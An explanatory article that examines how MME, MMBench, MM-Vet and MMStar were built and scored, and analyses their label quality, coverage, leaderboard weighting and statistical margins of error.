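# How reliable are multimodal benchmarks? Label quality, size and coverage in MME, MMBench, MM-Vet, MMStar and their successors

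## What is a multimodal benchmark, and what are these ones criticised for?

A multimodal benchmark is a fixed set of questions about images, each with a stored answer, that researchers use to compare AI models. "Multimodal" also covers sound and video, but four of the most widely used benchmarks, MME, MMBench, MM-Vet and MMStar, consist of still images and text. They test vision-language models, which are language models that take images as well as text as input. Researchers also call them multimodal large language models (MLLMs) or large vision-language models (LVLMs).

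*MME-Survey* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design of a multimodal model as three modules in sequence. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features. A connector converts those features into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model processes the converted image together with the user's question and produces an answer. This design complicates testing because the language model has learned from so much text that it can sometimes answer correctly without using the image.

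### Items, gold labels and answer formats

An item is one benchmark question, together with its image and any answer options. Its gold label is the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. Gold labels come from people who write them for the benchmark, from older datasets, or from a model that generates them.

Duan, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *VLMEvalKit*, the paper on an open-source testing toolkit, sort benchmarks into three answer formats: yes/no, multiple choice and free text. To see the difference, imagine a photograph of a bus stop. Three people are waiting, one of them under a yellow umbrella. A clock reads 8:40, and the timetable gives 8:55 for the next bus. An annotator could write these items about it (all three are invented):

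| Format | Question | Gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Are three people waiting at the stop? Please answer yes or no. | Yes |
| Multiple choice | What colour is the umbrella? A. Red B. Yellow C. Green D. Black | B |
| Free text | How long do these people have to wait for the next bus? | 15 minutes |

Grading yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions is almost mechanical. A program looks for "yes", "no" or an option letter in the response and compares it with the gold label. When a model gives a rambling response that doesn't name an option, the toolkit can use a language model to pick the option closest in meaning.

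Free-text answers are harder to grade. "A quarter of an hour" is a correct answer to the third question, but a program that searches for the exact words "15 minutes" would mark it wrong. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *MMBench*, criticise older datasets for this fault, where "bicycle" counts as an error if the gold label is "bike". One remedy is to have a second model, called a judge model, compare the response with the gold label and award a mark.

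### From answers to a score

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and papers usually state it as a percentage. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), for instance, gives an accuracy of 78.7% on MMStar for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking. MMStar has 1,500 questions, so the model answered about 1,180 correctly.

The same accuracy can reflect quite different amounts of knowledge, because models can guess. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and picks at random among *n* options on the rest, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. A model with 60% accuracy would then know only 20% of the answers on a yes/no test, but about 47% on a test with four options per question. When answers are free text, random guessing adds almost nothing to the score. The formula is only a rough guide because real models do not guess evenly. Liu and colleagues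 noticed, for example, that some favour a particular option letter.

MME and MMBench use stricter scoring rules to counter guessing, so their headline scores are not plain accuracies. MME has two questions per image and awards extra points when a model gets both right. MMBench uses circular evaluation, in which the model answers each question once for every rotation of its options and gets credit only if all the answers are correct. Some papers, including *PEAR* (2026), divide the MME score by its maximum of 2,800 and report a percentage, which a reader could easily mistake for an accuracy. A model that flipped a coin on every question would get half of them right but score 37.5% on this scale.

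### The four benchmarks

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has two yes/no questions for each of its 1,187 images, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. Ten of its 14 subtasks test perception, such as counting objects or recognising a landmark. The other four test what *MME* calls cognition, such as simple arithmetic or translating Chinese text in a photograph.

Liu and colleagues collected about 3,000 multiple-choice questions for MMBench, with two to four options each. They grouped the questions into 20 abilities, such as locating an object or judging a social relationship, so that developers could see a model's weaknesses as well as its rank.

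*MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) was designed to test whether a model can combine skills, such as reading the figures on a blackboard, working out who wrote them and doing the sum. Its 218 questions call for free-text answers, which GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, grades from 0 to 1.

Lin Chen and colleagues found that language models could answer many existing benchmark questions from the text alone. Their paper, *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), gives the example "What is the capital of Nebraska?" They then built MMStar by selecting 1,500 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and tried to keep only those that require the image.

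| Benchmark | First release | Questions | Format | What it set out to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 2023 | 2,374 | Yes/no | Perception and cognition in 14 subtasks |
| MMBench | 2023 | 2,974 (3,217 in a later count) | Multiple choice | 20 separate ability dimensions |
| MM-Vet | 2023 | 218 | Free text | Combinations of six core skills |
| MMStar | 2024 | 1,500 | Multiple choice | Skills that really depend on the image |

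### Why developers and leaderboards report them

A team that changes a model's training data or architecture needs to know whether the change helped. A benchmark gives a score within hours, which the team can compare with rivals' published scores, whereas trying the model out by hand cannot settle which of two similar versions is better. Liu and colleagues offered their ranking both as a direct comparison between models and as feedback for improving them.

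Researchers keep using the older benchmarks out of habit and convenience. The toolkit that Duan and colleagues maintain covers more than 330 benchmarks and 450 model configurations, and it can run a model on many of the benchmarks with a single command. Reporting MMBench or MMStar scores therefore gives a researcher years of comparable results with little extra work. *STAR-Pro* (September 2026), a paper on making vision-language models more efficient, evaluates on all four benchmarks. *PEAR* (October 2026) uses MME, MMStar and two other benchmarks to check general ability.

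Public leaderboards also encourage researchers to use these benchmarks. The core ranking of the OpenVLM Leaderboard, which Duan and colleagues also run, averages scores from eight benchmarks, including MMBench, MM-Vet and MMStar but not MME. The maintainers include MMBench for all-round capability, MM-Vet for what they call subjective evaluation, meaning scoring by a judge model, and MMStar in response to data contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Other researchers use this average unchanged, as *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) does when comparing general ability with finer visual knowledge.

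Duan and colleagues call the average a reliable indicator of general capability, but it gives each benchmark the same weight whatever its size, so one MM-Vet question counts almost seven times as much as one MMStar question. This can matter a good deal among the top models. In the September 2025 standings, SenseNova-V6-5-Pro led with 82.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5 came fifth with 79.9. SenseNova scored 89.4 on MM-Vet and GPT-5 scored 77.6. Because the average covers eight benchmarks, that 11.8-point difference on MM-Vet's 218 questions accounts for about 1.5 points of SenseNova's 2.3-point lead over GPT-5.

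### The criticism of 2024

In *MME-RealWorld*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make three complaints about existing benchmarks to justify building a much larger one of their own. They therefore had an interest in finding fault, but the group included an insider, Chaoyou Fu, the first author of MME.

Their first complaint is that many benchmarks, including MME, MMBench, MMStar, MM-Vet and two others, have fewer than 10,000 question-answer pairs, so scores can fluctuate widely. They are right that smaller benchmarks give less stable scores, but chance variation shrinks gradually as questions are added, with no sharp change at 10,000. That cutoff groups MM-Vet, which has 218 questions, with MMBench, which has around 3,000 and much more stable scores.

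Zhang and colleagues direct the second complaint, about annotation quality, at SEED-Bench and MMT-Bench, two larger sets whose labels came from models, and not at any of these four. They reason that a label can be no better than the model that wrote it, and they point out that the best model in their own tests reached only about 50% accuracy. This is a reason to suspect the labels, but the 50% comes from questions they had designed to be unusually hard, so it doesn't show how often a model mislabels the easier images in SEED-Bench.

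Their comparison table also marks which benchmarks rely entirely on human annotation. MME and MMBench get a tick, and MM-Vet and MMStar get a cross. Neither mark reliably shows whether the labels are correct. Yu and colleagues wrote the gold labels for 155 of MM-Vet's 218 questions themselves and took another 50 from the internet, so the cross does not mean that a model wrote the answers. Liu and colleagues list ChatGPT as the source of the questions and answers for one group of MMBench items, which seems inconsistent with the tick.

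The third complaint is that the benchmarks are too easy. On some, including MMBench, the best models had reached 80 to 90%, and the gaps between leading models had become too narrow to show which was better. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this to low image resolution, but their figures only partly fit that explanation. Average image sizes are similar in MMBench (512 by 270 pixels) and MMStar (512 by 375), yet LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, scored 64.3 on MMBench and 30.3 on MMStar. Difficulty evidently depends on what a question requires as well as on image resolution. In 2024 the complaint was fair for MMBench but much less so for MMStar, where the best of the 16 models in the original paper scored 57.1%.

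In the September 2025 standings, the top ten models scored within about two points of each other on MMBench, from 86.2 to 88.3. Their scores varied more on MMStar (72.6 to 82.1) and MM-Vet (74.6 to 89.4). A Stanford database, AIMS's *MMBench V1.1 recorded answers*, holds responses from 251 models and lists MMBench as saturated, meaning that nearly all models now do so well that it no longer separates them.

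Zhang and colleagues addressed coverage through their choice of images, though it was not one of the three complaints. They gathered images from five domains: text in everyday scenes, satellite and aerial photographs, diagrams and tables, driving, and surveillance cameras. They picked these because people find such images difficult and could use a model's help with them. MME, by contrast, relies heavily on film posters, celebrities, landmarks, artworks and ordinary scenes. MM-Vet's only medical images are three chest X-rays.

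### Size, label quality and coverage

A benchmark can do well on one of these and badly on another. Size is the number of questions behind a score, and the fewer there are, the more luck can move the score. Label quality is the share of gold labels that are right and beyond reasonable dispute. If a fourth person stands half hidden in the bus-stop photograph, the label "yes" is wrong and penalises models that count correctly. If one of the three might only be walking past, the item is ambiguous. Coverage is the range of images and tasks that the questions sample. A model's high score on posters and landmarks is weak evidence about how it will handle a satellite photograph, even if the benchmark has many carefully labelled questions.

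## How were MME, MMBench, MM-Vet and MMStar built and scored?

MME, MMBench, MM-Vet and MMStar differ in where their images come from, how their gold labels were obtained, what they test and how they score replies, so their scores do not share a common scale. For example, a model that guesses at random scores about 25% on MMStar, 37.5% of the maximum on MME, and close to zero on MMBench and MM-Vet.

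### MME: two opposite questions about each image

Fu and colleagues wanted to avoid questions that models might have seen during training, so they wrote every question and answer by hand and meant to use public datasets as little as possible. But 1,057 of the 1,187 images came from existing datasets, and the other 130 are new.

| Subtasks | Images in each | Where the images came from |
|---|---|---|
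| Existence, count, position, colour | 30 | COCO, a public set of everyday photographs |
| Film posters | 147 | Public dataset |
| Celebrities | 170 | Public dataset |
| Scenes, landmarks, artworks | 200 | Public datasets |
| Reading text | 20 | Existing dataset |
| Commonsense reasoning | 70 | New photographs and AI-generated pictures |
| Arithmetic, translation, code | 20 | New photographs |

The two questions about an image differ only in their content, and both end with "Please answer yes or no." For the bus-stop photograph, one question might ask whether three people are waiting and the other whether five are. Fu and colleagues also tried multiple-choice questions but found that the models of 2023 often could not follow the longer instructions.

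MME scores each subtask by adding two percentages. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and accuracy+ is the share of images for which it answers both questions correctly. Each subtask therefore has a maximum score of 200, which makes the ten perception subtasks worth 2,000 points and the four cognition subtasks worth 800.

A model that guesses yes or no at random has an expected accuracy of 50% and an expected accuracy+ of 25% (1/2 × 1/2), for an expected score of 75 per subtask. A model that always answers "yes" gets exactly one of the two questions about each image right, so its accuracy is 50%, its accuracy+ is zero and its score is 50. PandaGPT, an early open model, had this result on the count, position, colour and text-reading subtasks. Its accuracy matched random guessing, but its accuracy+ of zero shows that it never distinguished between the two questions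 about an image.

The sum also gives an estimate of the share of images for which a model can answer both questions without guessing. Suppose it answers both correctly for a share *k* of the images and guesses yes or no at random for the rest. Its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 and its expected accuracy+ is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which add up to 0.75 + 1.25*k*. A model that scores 150 out of 200, or 75% of the points, would then have *k* = 0.6.

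Each MME subtask is worth 200 points, regardless of how many images it has. One wrong answer lowers the score by 7.5 points in code reasoning (2.5 from accuracy and 5 from accuracy+), but by only 0.75 in landmark recognition. The four subtasks on reading text, arithmetic, translation and code have 80 images in total, under 7% of the benchmark's images, but account for 800 of its 2,800 points.

A single quirk in a model's behaviour can therefore change its rank. GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available vision-language model, came tenth in perception with 1,409 points after scoring zero on the celebrity subtask. The zero is almost certainly because it declines to identify people in photographs, which Liu and colleagues saw it do when they tested it on MMBench. With full marks for celebrities it would have come second. The zero fairly reflects what a user would get, but it is due more to OpenAI's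 policy than to the model's visual ability.

Later papers do not always describe the scoring in full. For example, *Beyond Logits* (2026), a paper on reducing false statements about images, describes MME's measure as accuracy over individual questions and omits accuracy+.

### MMBench: how do you grade a reply that names no option?

Liu and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions despite the problem Fu and colleagues had encountered, and built a way to handle models that reply in their own words. The details below come from version 1.1, the April 2024 revision. It has 3,217 questions, the number given in recent papers such as *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026).

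The team prepared 10 to 20 sample questions for each of the 20 abilities. Volunteers, all undergraduate or graduate students, then extended the set until every ability had at least 125 questions. For 2,590 items (80.5%), the image came from the internet and the team wrote the question, options and answer. The other 627 items use images from a dozen older sources, including 179 from COCO and 156 from ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions. According to the main text, the team wrote new questions for these images too. According to the list of sources, however, the question or answer for 588 of the items may have come from the original dataset.

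Liu and colleagues published the answers to about 40% of the questions. They keep the rest secret, and developers send their models' replies to a server for scoring. This makes it harder for the answers to end up in training data, but outsiders cannot check most of the gold labels directly.

#### Filters for bad items

The team used models to find two common faults in the volunteers' drafts. To catch questions that do not need the image, they gave only the text to three language models, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Qwen-Max. People then reviewed the questions these models could answer and removed the unsuitable ones. It is unclear how many models had to answer a question correctly for it to be reviewed. The main text sets the threshold at more than half of the models, while the appendix sets it at "more than two" of the three, which would mean all of them.

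To catch wrong labels and faulty questions, the team ran five vision-language models on every item. If all five failed, a person checked the item and removed it if it was wrong. Unanimous failure is a sensible warning sign, since a capable model's answer should differ from a wrong label. But the filter misses any wrong label that matches even one model's answer. For example, if a picture shows four people at a bus stop and both the annotator and one model count three, the item passes without a second human check.

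The team also tried the filters on MME and SEED-Bench and found faulty items in both. They give examples but no error rate. The finding matters for MME because Fu and colleagues describe their data collection without mentioning a second annotator or a search for errors.

#### Matching replies to options

When the scoring program finds no option letter in a reply, GPT-4 matches the reply to an option or returns the letter Z if none fits.

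This step raised some models' scores substantially. VisualGLM-6B, a small open model, gave a recognisable letter only 65% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 63.1% once GPT-4 interpreted the remaining replies. GPT-4V gained 3.6 points.

Volunteers matched by hand about 420 of the replies that the program could not read, and GPT-4 made the same match for 91.5% of them. About 8% of GPT-4V's replies needed this step, so the disputed matches would amount to about 0.7% of all its answers. When Liu and colleagues used other language models as the matcher, the scores of the leading commercial models changed by at most 0.3 points.

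Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SEED-Bench*, objected to the original version of this method, in which ChatGPT did the matching and agreed with people 87% of the time. Instead of using replies, they calculate the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question and take the most probable option as its answer. This removes matching errors, but it requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which companies do not always offer, and it tests something different from what a user sees.

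#### Circular evaluation

Circular evaluation counters the models' preference for certain option letters. The umbrella question from the bus-stop example would produce four passes:

| Pass | A | B | C | D | Correct letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Yellow | Green | Black | B |
| 2 | Yellow | Green | Black | Red | A |
| 3 | Green | Black | Red | Yellow | D |
| 4 | Black | Red | Yellow | Green | C |

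A model that always answers B is right in only one of the four passes, so it gets no credit. A model that guesses at random each time gets all four right with probability (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, or about 0.4%. Guessing succeeds more often on MMBench questions with fewer options, with a probability of (1/3)³, or 3.7%, for three options and (1/2)², or 25%, for two.

These figures assume that the guesses are independent, but a model may guess the same answer in every pass, and circular evaluation does not prevent this from earning credit. For example, a model that cannot see an umbrella might always pick "black" because many umbrellas are black. It would choose black in all four passes and get full credit whenever the umbrella is black. On a four-option question, a consistent guess has a one-in-four chance of being right even if the model's preference is unrelated to the correct answer. This is one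 reason language models that cannot see the images score well above 0.4% on MMBench.

The rule can change which model comes out ahead. Liu and colleagues compared it with asking once, using models from early 2024 and the part of MMBench with public answers:

| Model | Asked once (%) | Circular evaluation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 85.1 | 74.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 85.1 | 76.4 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8 | 79.1 |
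| Gemini Pro Vision | 82.6 | 70.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.8 | 67.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.7 | 62.5 |
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7 | 2.6 |

InternLM-XComposer2 trails GPT-4V by 1.3 points when each question is asked once but leads it by 4.8 under circular evaluation. Refusals explain part of this reversal, because one refusal in any pass fails the whole question. Liu and colleagues estimated that refusals lowered GPT-4V's score by about two points on the questions with unpublished answers. Most of the reversal must therefore have another cause, probably that GPT-4V's answers varied more when the options moved.

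The rule is most useful for OpenFlamingo v2. Rotation removes almost all of its 36.7% score, which would otherwise suggest weak but real ability. Stronger models lose much less than they would if their errors in each pass were independent. If GPT-4V had an 85.1% chance of being right in each pass, regardless of the others, it would be right in all four only 52% of the time. Its actual score of 74.3% means that it mostly got the same questions right and wrong each time.

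### MM-Vet: partial credit from GPT-4

Yu and colleagues dropped fixed answer options to test tasks such as explaining a joke or writing a short text about an image. They collected 187 images from the internet and wrote 205 questions about them. The other 13 images, with one question each, come from two research datasets. Ten are from VCR, a dataset of questions about people in film scenes, and the team reworded their questions for free-text answers. The other three are chest X-rays.

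MM-Vet labels each question with whichever of six skills it requires: recognition, knowledge, reading text, spatial awareness, language generation and mathematics. The questions cover 16 combinations of these skills. For instance, a question that involves finding a price on a floor plan and doing a sum with it would combine reading, spatial awareness and mathematics.

GPT-4 grades each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the benchmark score is the average grade as a percentage. The grading prompt contains seven worked examples. Several use an equation whose correct solutions are −1 and −5. A reply that gives both solutions earns 1, a reply that gives only one earns 0.5, and "x = 3" earns 0. Another example gives 0.4 to an explanation of a meme that gets the facts right but misses why they are funny.

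The judge model gets the question, the gold label and the reply without the image, so it can check whether the reply agrees with the label but not whether the label fits the image. If an annotator misread a sign, the judge marks a correct reading wrong.

Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4's grading on 138 questions with answers that people could mark objectively. Its grades differed from human grades by an average of 0.042 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.137 for Claude 3 Opus, the next best judge model, and 0.273 for searching the reply for keywords. Without the worked examples, GPT-4's average difference rose to 0.063. Adding other models to GPT-4 as a panel of judges made the grades less accurate.

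This is good evidence for the short factual questions, but the comparison leaves out the other 80, presumably the more open-ended ones, where two people would also disagree more often. All the replies came from one system, MM-ReAct, which itself uses GPT-4 to compose its answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4 grades other models' styles equally well. The average difference also doesn't show whether GPT-4 grades too leniently or too harshly. Random errors would largely cancel out over 218 questions, but a consistent leniency of 0.042 would raise a model's score by 4.2 points.

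GPT-4 can give the same reply different grades, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Yu and colleagues therefore grade every set of MM-Vet replies five times and report the average. The spread was small, 0.1 to 0.6 points for the models in their main comparison. *MM-Vet v2* (2024), an enlarged version that adds questions about sequences of images and text, also averages five rounds of grading for this reason.

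### MMStar: 22,401 candidates, 1,500 survivors

The teams behind MME, MMBench and MM-Vet wrote most of their questions, while MMStar's team selected all of its questions from older benchmarks. In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, Lin Chen and colleagues describe a pool drawn from six sources. Questions about natural images came from MMBench and SEED-Bench, and those on science, diagrams and mathematics came from MMMU, ScienceQA, AI2D and MathVista.

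| Stage | Items left | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | 22,401 | The team combined items from six benchmarks |
| Text-only filter | 11,607 | They dropped items that more than two of eight language models answered without the image |
| Manual selection | 1,500 | Three experts chose items by content and difficulty |

The eight language models were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and six open models with at least 20 billion parameters. The filter removed 10,794 items, or 48% of the pool. Some of these must have been questions that depend on the image, because models can guess correctly. If eight models each guess at random among four options, there is a 32% chance that at least three are right, which is enough for the filter to discard the question. It would therefore lose nearly a third of the questions that depend on the image. Losing good items does little harm when the pool is so large, but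 the 48% overstates the share of questions that can be answered without the image.

Next, the team ran 16 vision-language models on the remaining items and sorted the items by how many models answered them correctly: easy (12 to 16), moderate (8 to 11), hard (4 to 7) and tough (0 to 3). The experts then picked items that couldn't be answered without the image and that covered a range of skills, mostly ones that demanded advanced ability. The final set has 250 items for each of six skills, from coarse perception to mathematics.

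The experts' listed criteria do not include checking the gold label. They may well have noticed errors as they read, but the procedure makes errors more likely to reach them. Good models fail a mislabeled question, so it looks like a difficult one. Liu and colleagues treated any item that every model failed as suspect and sent it to a person. MMStar puts such items in its "tough" group, which the team deliberately drew on for variety. The text-only filter also tends to keep mislabeled items, because a language model that knows the right answer from general knowledge will not match the wrong label.

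The model answers each question once, a program identifies the chosen option by fixed rules, and the score is accuracy. The paper reports that random choice scores 24.6%. The program does not use GPT-4 to interpret replies that don't fit the rules, so a model may lose marks for a correct answer that is worded unusually. The experience with MMBench suggests this could matter for models that do not keep to the format.

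### Four routes to a gold label

Behind these benchmarks are four ways of getting a gold label, and each tends to go wrong differently.

| Route | How it works | Example | Typical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The team copies an item with its answer from an older dataset | MMStar | Old errors carry over |
| Converted by rule | A program turns an existing annotation into a question | Parts of MMT-Bench | The annotation does not quite fit the new question |
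| Written by a model | A language model writes the question and answer | Image questions in SEED-Bench | The model misdescribes the image |
| Written by people | Annotators look at the image and write both | MME | Oversights and differing judgements |

A benchmark can combine several ways of sourcing questions, and a question and its label can be reused more than once. For example, a ScienceQA question that MMBench adopted could have ended up in MMStar, which drew its candidate questions from both. *SEED-Bench-2* (2023), a successor to SEED-Bench, used an automatic pipeline for some abilities, adapted existing datasets for others, and had people create questions with GPT models where no suitable data existed.

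SEED-Bench and MMT-Bench are the two that Zhang and colleagues named when they criticised model-made annotations. Their construction differs more than that criticism implies.

SEED-Bench has 19,242 questions about images and videos. For the images, Li and colleagues first ran computer-vision programs that captioned each picture, outlined and named the objects, listed attributes such as colour, and transcribed any text. ChatGPT then received these descriptions, without the picture, and wrote questions with four options and a marked answer, while GPT-4 did the same for the reasoning questions. The team discarded the 5.52% of questions that three language models could all answer from the text alone. Finally, human annotators chose the correct option for every question and removed those with no right answer, several right answers or too little evidence in the image.

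MMT-Bench relies more on older datasets, and Ying, Meng and colleagues (2024) classify it as "repurposed". They listed 162 subtasks, found public datasets for them and put the annotations into a common format. Hand-written rules or ChatGPT then turned the annotations into 31,325 multiple-choice questions. In one subtask, the model must find the photograph that matches a sketch. The dataset already records the matching photograph, so a program uses it as the right answer and adds random photographs as wrong ones. In video captioning, ChatGPT writes only the wrong options.

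### Can a label be better than the model that wrote it?

The limit that Zhang and colleagues describe would hold if the model answered a question about an image and nobody checked the result, but neither benchmark works that way.

In MMT-Bench, ChatGPT writes questions from annotations that already contain the answer. If the dataset names a sketched animal, for example, ChatGPT does not need to recognise it. The answers can therefore be correct even if ChatGPT could not have worked them out itself. Their quality depends on the original annotations and on how accurately ChatGPT rewords them.

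SEED-Bench is a harder test of the argument, because its image descriptions also come from models. If the vision programs report two dogs where there are three, any question ChatGPT writes about the number of dogs will have the wrong answer. Li and colleagues warn ChatGPT that the descriptions may be inaccurate and tell it to ask only when confident. This helps somewhat, since it is easier to choose a question you can answer than to answer whatever someone asks, but ChatGPT still can't see a dog that the descriptions leave out.

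Human review can catch a model's labelling mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets 20% of its labels wrong and that reviewers find and discard 90% of these. Out of 1,000 items, they would discard 180, leaving 820, of which 20 (2.4%) are wrong. A reviewed set can therefore be far more accurate than the model that drafted it. It is hard to judge how close SEED-Bench comes to this, because Li and colleagues do not report how many people reviewed each item, how often they agreed or how many items they discarded. They also do not say whether the annotators could see ChatGPT's answer, which would have tempted them to accept it.

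Zhang and colleagues are right that the models' weaknesses affect these benchmarks, but it does not follow that the labels can be no better than the models. The argument is stronger for the questions than for the labels, because a reviewer who rejects bad questions cannot recover the ones the model never generated. If the vision programs miss small or unusual objects, the benchmark will contain few questions about them. SEED-Bench has 4,649 questions about where an object is and 85 about reading text. That imbalance may partly reflect what the software could extract easily, though the choice of images must also have contributed.

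### Which benchmarks are "fully human"?

Six of the ticks and crosses in Zhang and colleagues' comparison table can be set against the accounts of the teams that built the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Mark | What its builders describe | Does the mark fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME | Tick | People wrote every question and answer | Yes |
| MMBench | Tick | People wrote most items and may have copied some from older datasets; GPT-4 translated the Chinese version and people checked it | Mostly, for the English version |
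| MM-Vet | Cross | The team wrote 155 answers, found 50 online and took 13 from datasets; GPT-4 only grades | Not if the cross means that a model wrote the labels |
| MMStar | Cross | Labels come from six benchmarks, including SEED-Bench; models filter and people select | Yes |
| SEED-Bench | Cross | Models wrote the image questions; people chose the final answers | Yes for the questions, no for the final answers |
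| MMT-Bench | Cross | Rules or ChatGPT converted existing annotations | Yes, but much of the information came from older datasets |

Whether MMBench deserves the tick depends on the version. Liu and colleagues have named ChatGPT as the source of one group of items, but in the source list of their April 2024 revision they credit every English question to their own team or to an older dataset. Zhang and colleagues count 3,217 questions, so they were describing the revision, and the tick is reasonable for its English questions.

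The crosses cover very different cases, and the column doesn't show whether anyone checked the labels after writing them. SEED-Bench has a cross even though it sent each model-drafted item to a human annotator. The accuracy of the labels in MME, which has a tick, depends on its writers' first attempt.

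## How far can chance move a score when a benchmark has few questions?

Chance can move a model's score by up to about 6.6 points in either direction on MM-Vet, which has 218 questions, and by up to about 2.5 points on MMStar, which has 1,500. Most of this variation comes from which questions happened to be included. If MM-Vet had contained a different 218 questions of the same kind, every model would have scored somewhat differently.

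### The margin of error on one score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an unlimited pool of similar questions. A model's benchmark score then estimates its score on the whole pool, which is what people usually want to know.

Suppose a model would answer a share *p* of the pool correctly. Each question scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). If the questions are independent, the average of *n* of them has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of this is the standard error:

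SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true score about 95% of the time. For a model that scores 60% on MMStar's 1,500 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,500), or 1.3 points, so the margin is 2.5 points in either direction.

| Set of questions | Number | Accuracy assumed | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED-Bench, reading text | 85 | 50% | ±10.6 |
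| MM-Vet | 218 | 50% | ±6.6 at most |
| One of MMStar's six skills | 250 | 60% | ±6.1 |
| MMStar | 1,500 | 60% | ±2.5 |
| MMBench | 3,217 | 87% | ±1.2 |
| MME-RealWorld | 29,429 | 50% | ±0.6 |

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. MM-Vet would need 872 questions to bring its margin down to 3.3 points. Scores for single skills are much less certain than totals. An MMBench ability with 125 questions has a margin of almost 6 points even for a model that scores 87%, which limits how well developers can use the benchmark to find their models' weaknesses.

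The MM-Vet figure is an upper bound because MM-Vet's items can earn partial credit. A score *s* between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so for a given average the variance is greatest when every item scores 0 or 1. If a quarter of the items scored 0, half scored 0.5 and a quarter scored 1, the average would still be 50% but the margin would shrink to 4.7 points. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the right-or-wrong formula for fractional scores, which made some of its error bars too wide.

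No benchmark team really draws at random, and these margins do not allow for the kinds of question that a benchmark leaves out.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models usually answer the same questions, so an easy set of questions raises both scores. The margin of error on a single score is therefore the wrong measure for comparing them. Miller recommends a paired analysis, which uses the difference between the two models on each question.

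When two models answer the same *n* questions, each scored right or wrong, only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the gap between their scores. If those questions make up a share *d* of the total and the gap is *g*, the standard error of the gap is √((*d* − *g*²)/*n*), or roughly √(*d*/*n*) when the gap is small.

Suppose that on 300 of MMStar's 1,500 questions (20%), one model is right and the other is wrong. If the models were equally good, each would get about 150 of these right. The gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level once one model gets about 34 more right than the other, say 167 to 133, which is a difference of 2.3 points on the full benchmark. If the two scores were compared as if they came from separate tests, the gap would have to be about 3.5 points. On MM-Vet, treating its items as right or wrong, the models would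 differ on about 44 questions, and the gap would have to exceed 5.9 points.

| Questions | Models differ on (20%) | Gap needed for significance (points) | True gap the test would detect 80% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 218 | 44 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| 1,500 | 300 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 3,217 | 643 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 29,429 | 5,886 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The last column is larger because a true gap equal to the threshold would produce a measured gap below it in about half of all draws. Miller uses this kind of calculation to recommend at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, after finding that 969 would detect a 3-point gap 80% of the time. The example seems to contain an arithmetic error, because its assumptions give a variance of 1/12 for the difference, not 1/9, which would lower the number to about 730. But those assumptions suit graded scores better than right-or-wrong answers, which would require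 about 1,740 questions at 20% disagreement, slightly more than MMStar has.

The 20% is only an illustration, and the real share varies between pairs of models. Calculating it requires both models' answers to each question, not just their scores. Duan and colleagues publish these answers for the models on their leaderboard.

SenseNova-V6-5-Pro's 11.8-point lead over GPT-5 on MM-Vet exceeds even the unpaired threshold for those two scores, about 6.9 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. On MMBench, the top ten models were all within 2.1 points of each other. If two of them differ on 10% of the questions, the gap between them has to exceed about 1.1 points to distinguish them. By that standard, first place can be distinguished from tenth, but most neighbours in the ranking can't be told apart.

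Ranking ten models means comparing 45 pairs. At the 5% level, about two of those pairs would look different by chance even if all ten models were equally good. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 45, which raises the MMBench threshold from 1.1 to 1.8 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) tested six open models on 1,497 text-only questions, almost the same number as in MMStar, and concluded that claims about rank need both paired tests and a correction for multiple comparisons.

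### MME's questions come in pairs

The formula assumes independent questions, but MME has two questions for each image. If an image is blurred or crowded, a model is likely to get both wrong, so the second answer adds less information than an answer about a new image would. With a correlation *r* between the two answers, the standard error of the accuracy becomes √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + *r*)/*n*). At *r* = 1, MME's 2,374 questions give the same standard error as 1,187 independent questions.

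The correlation can also be negative. It is −1 for a model that always answers "yes", so that model's 50% accuracy has no sampling error.

Statisticians call such groups clusters. Miller measured their effect on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large once the calculation allowed for the shared passages. MME's clusters have only two questions each, so the same correction can't increase the standard error by more than a factor of 1.4.

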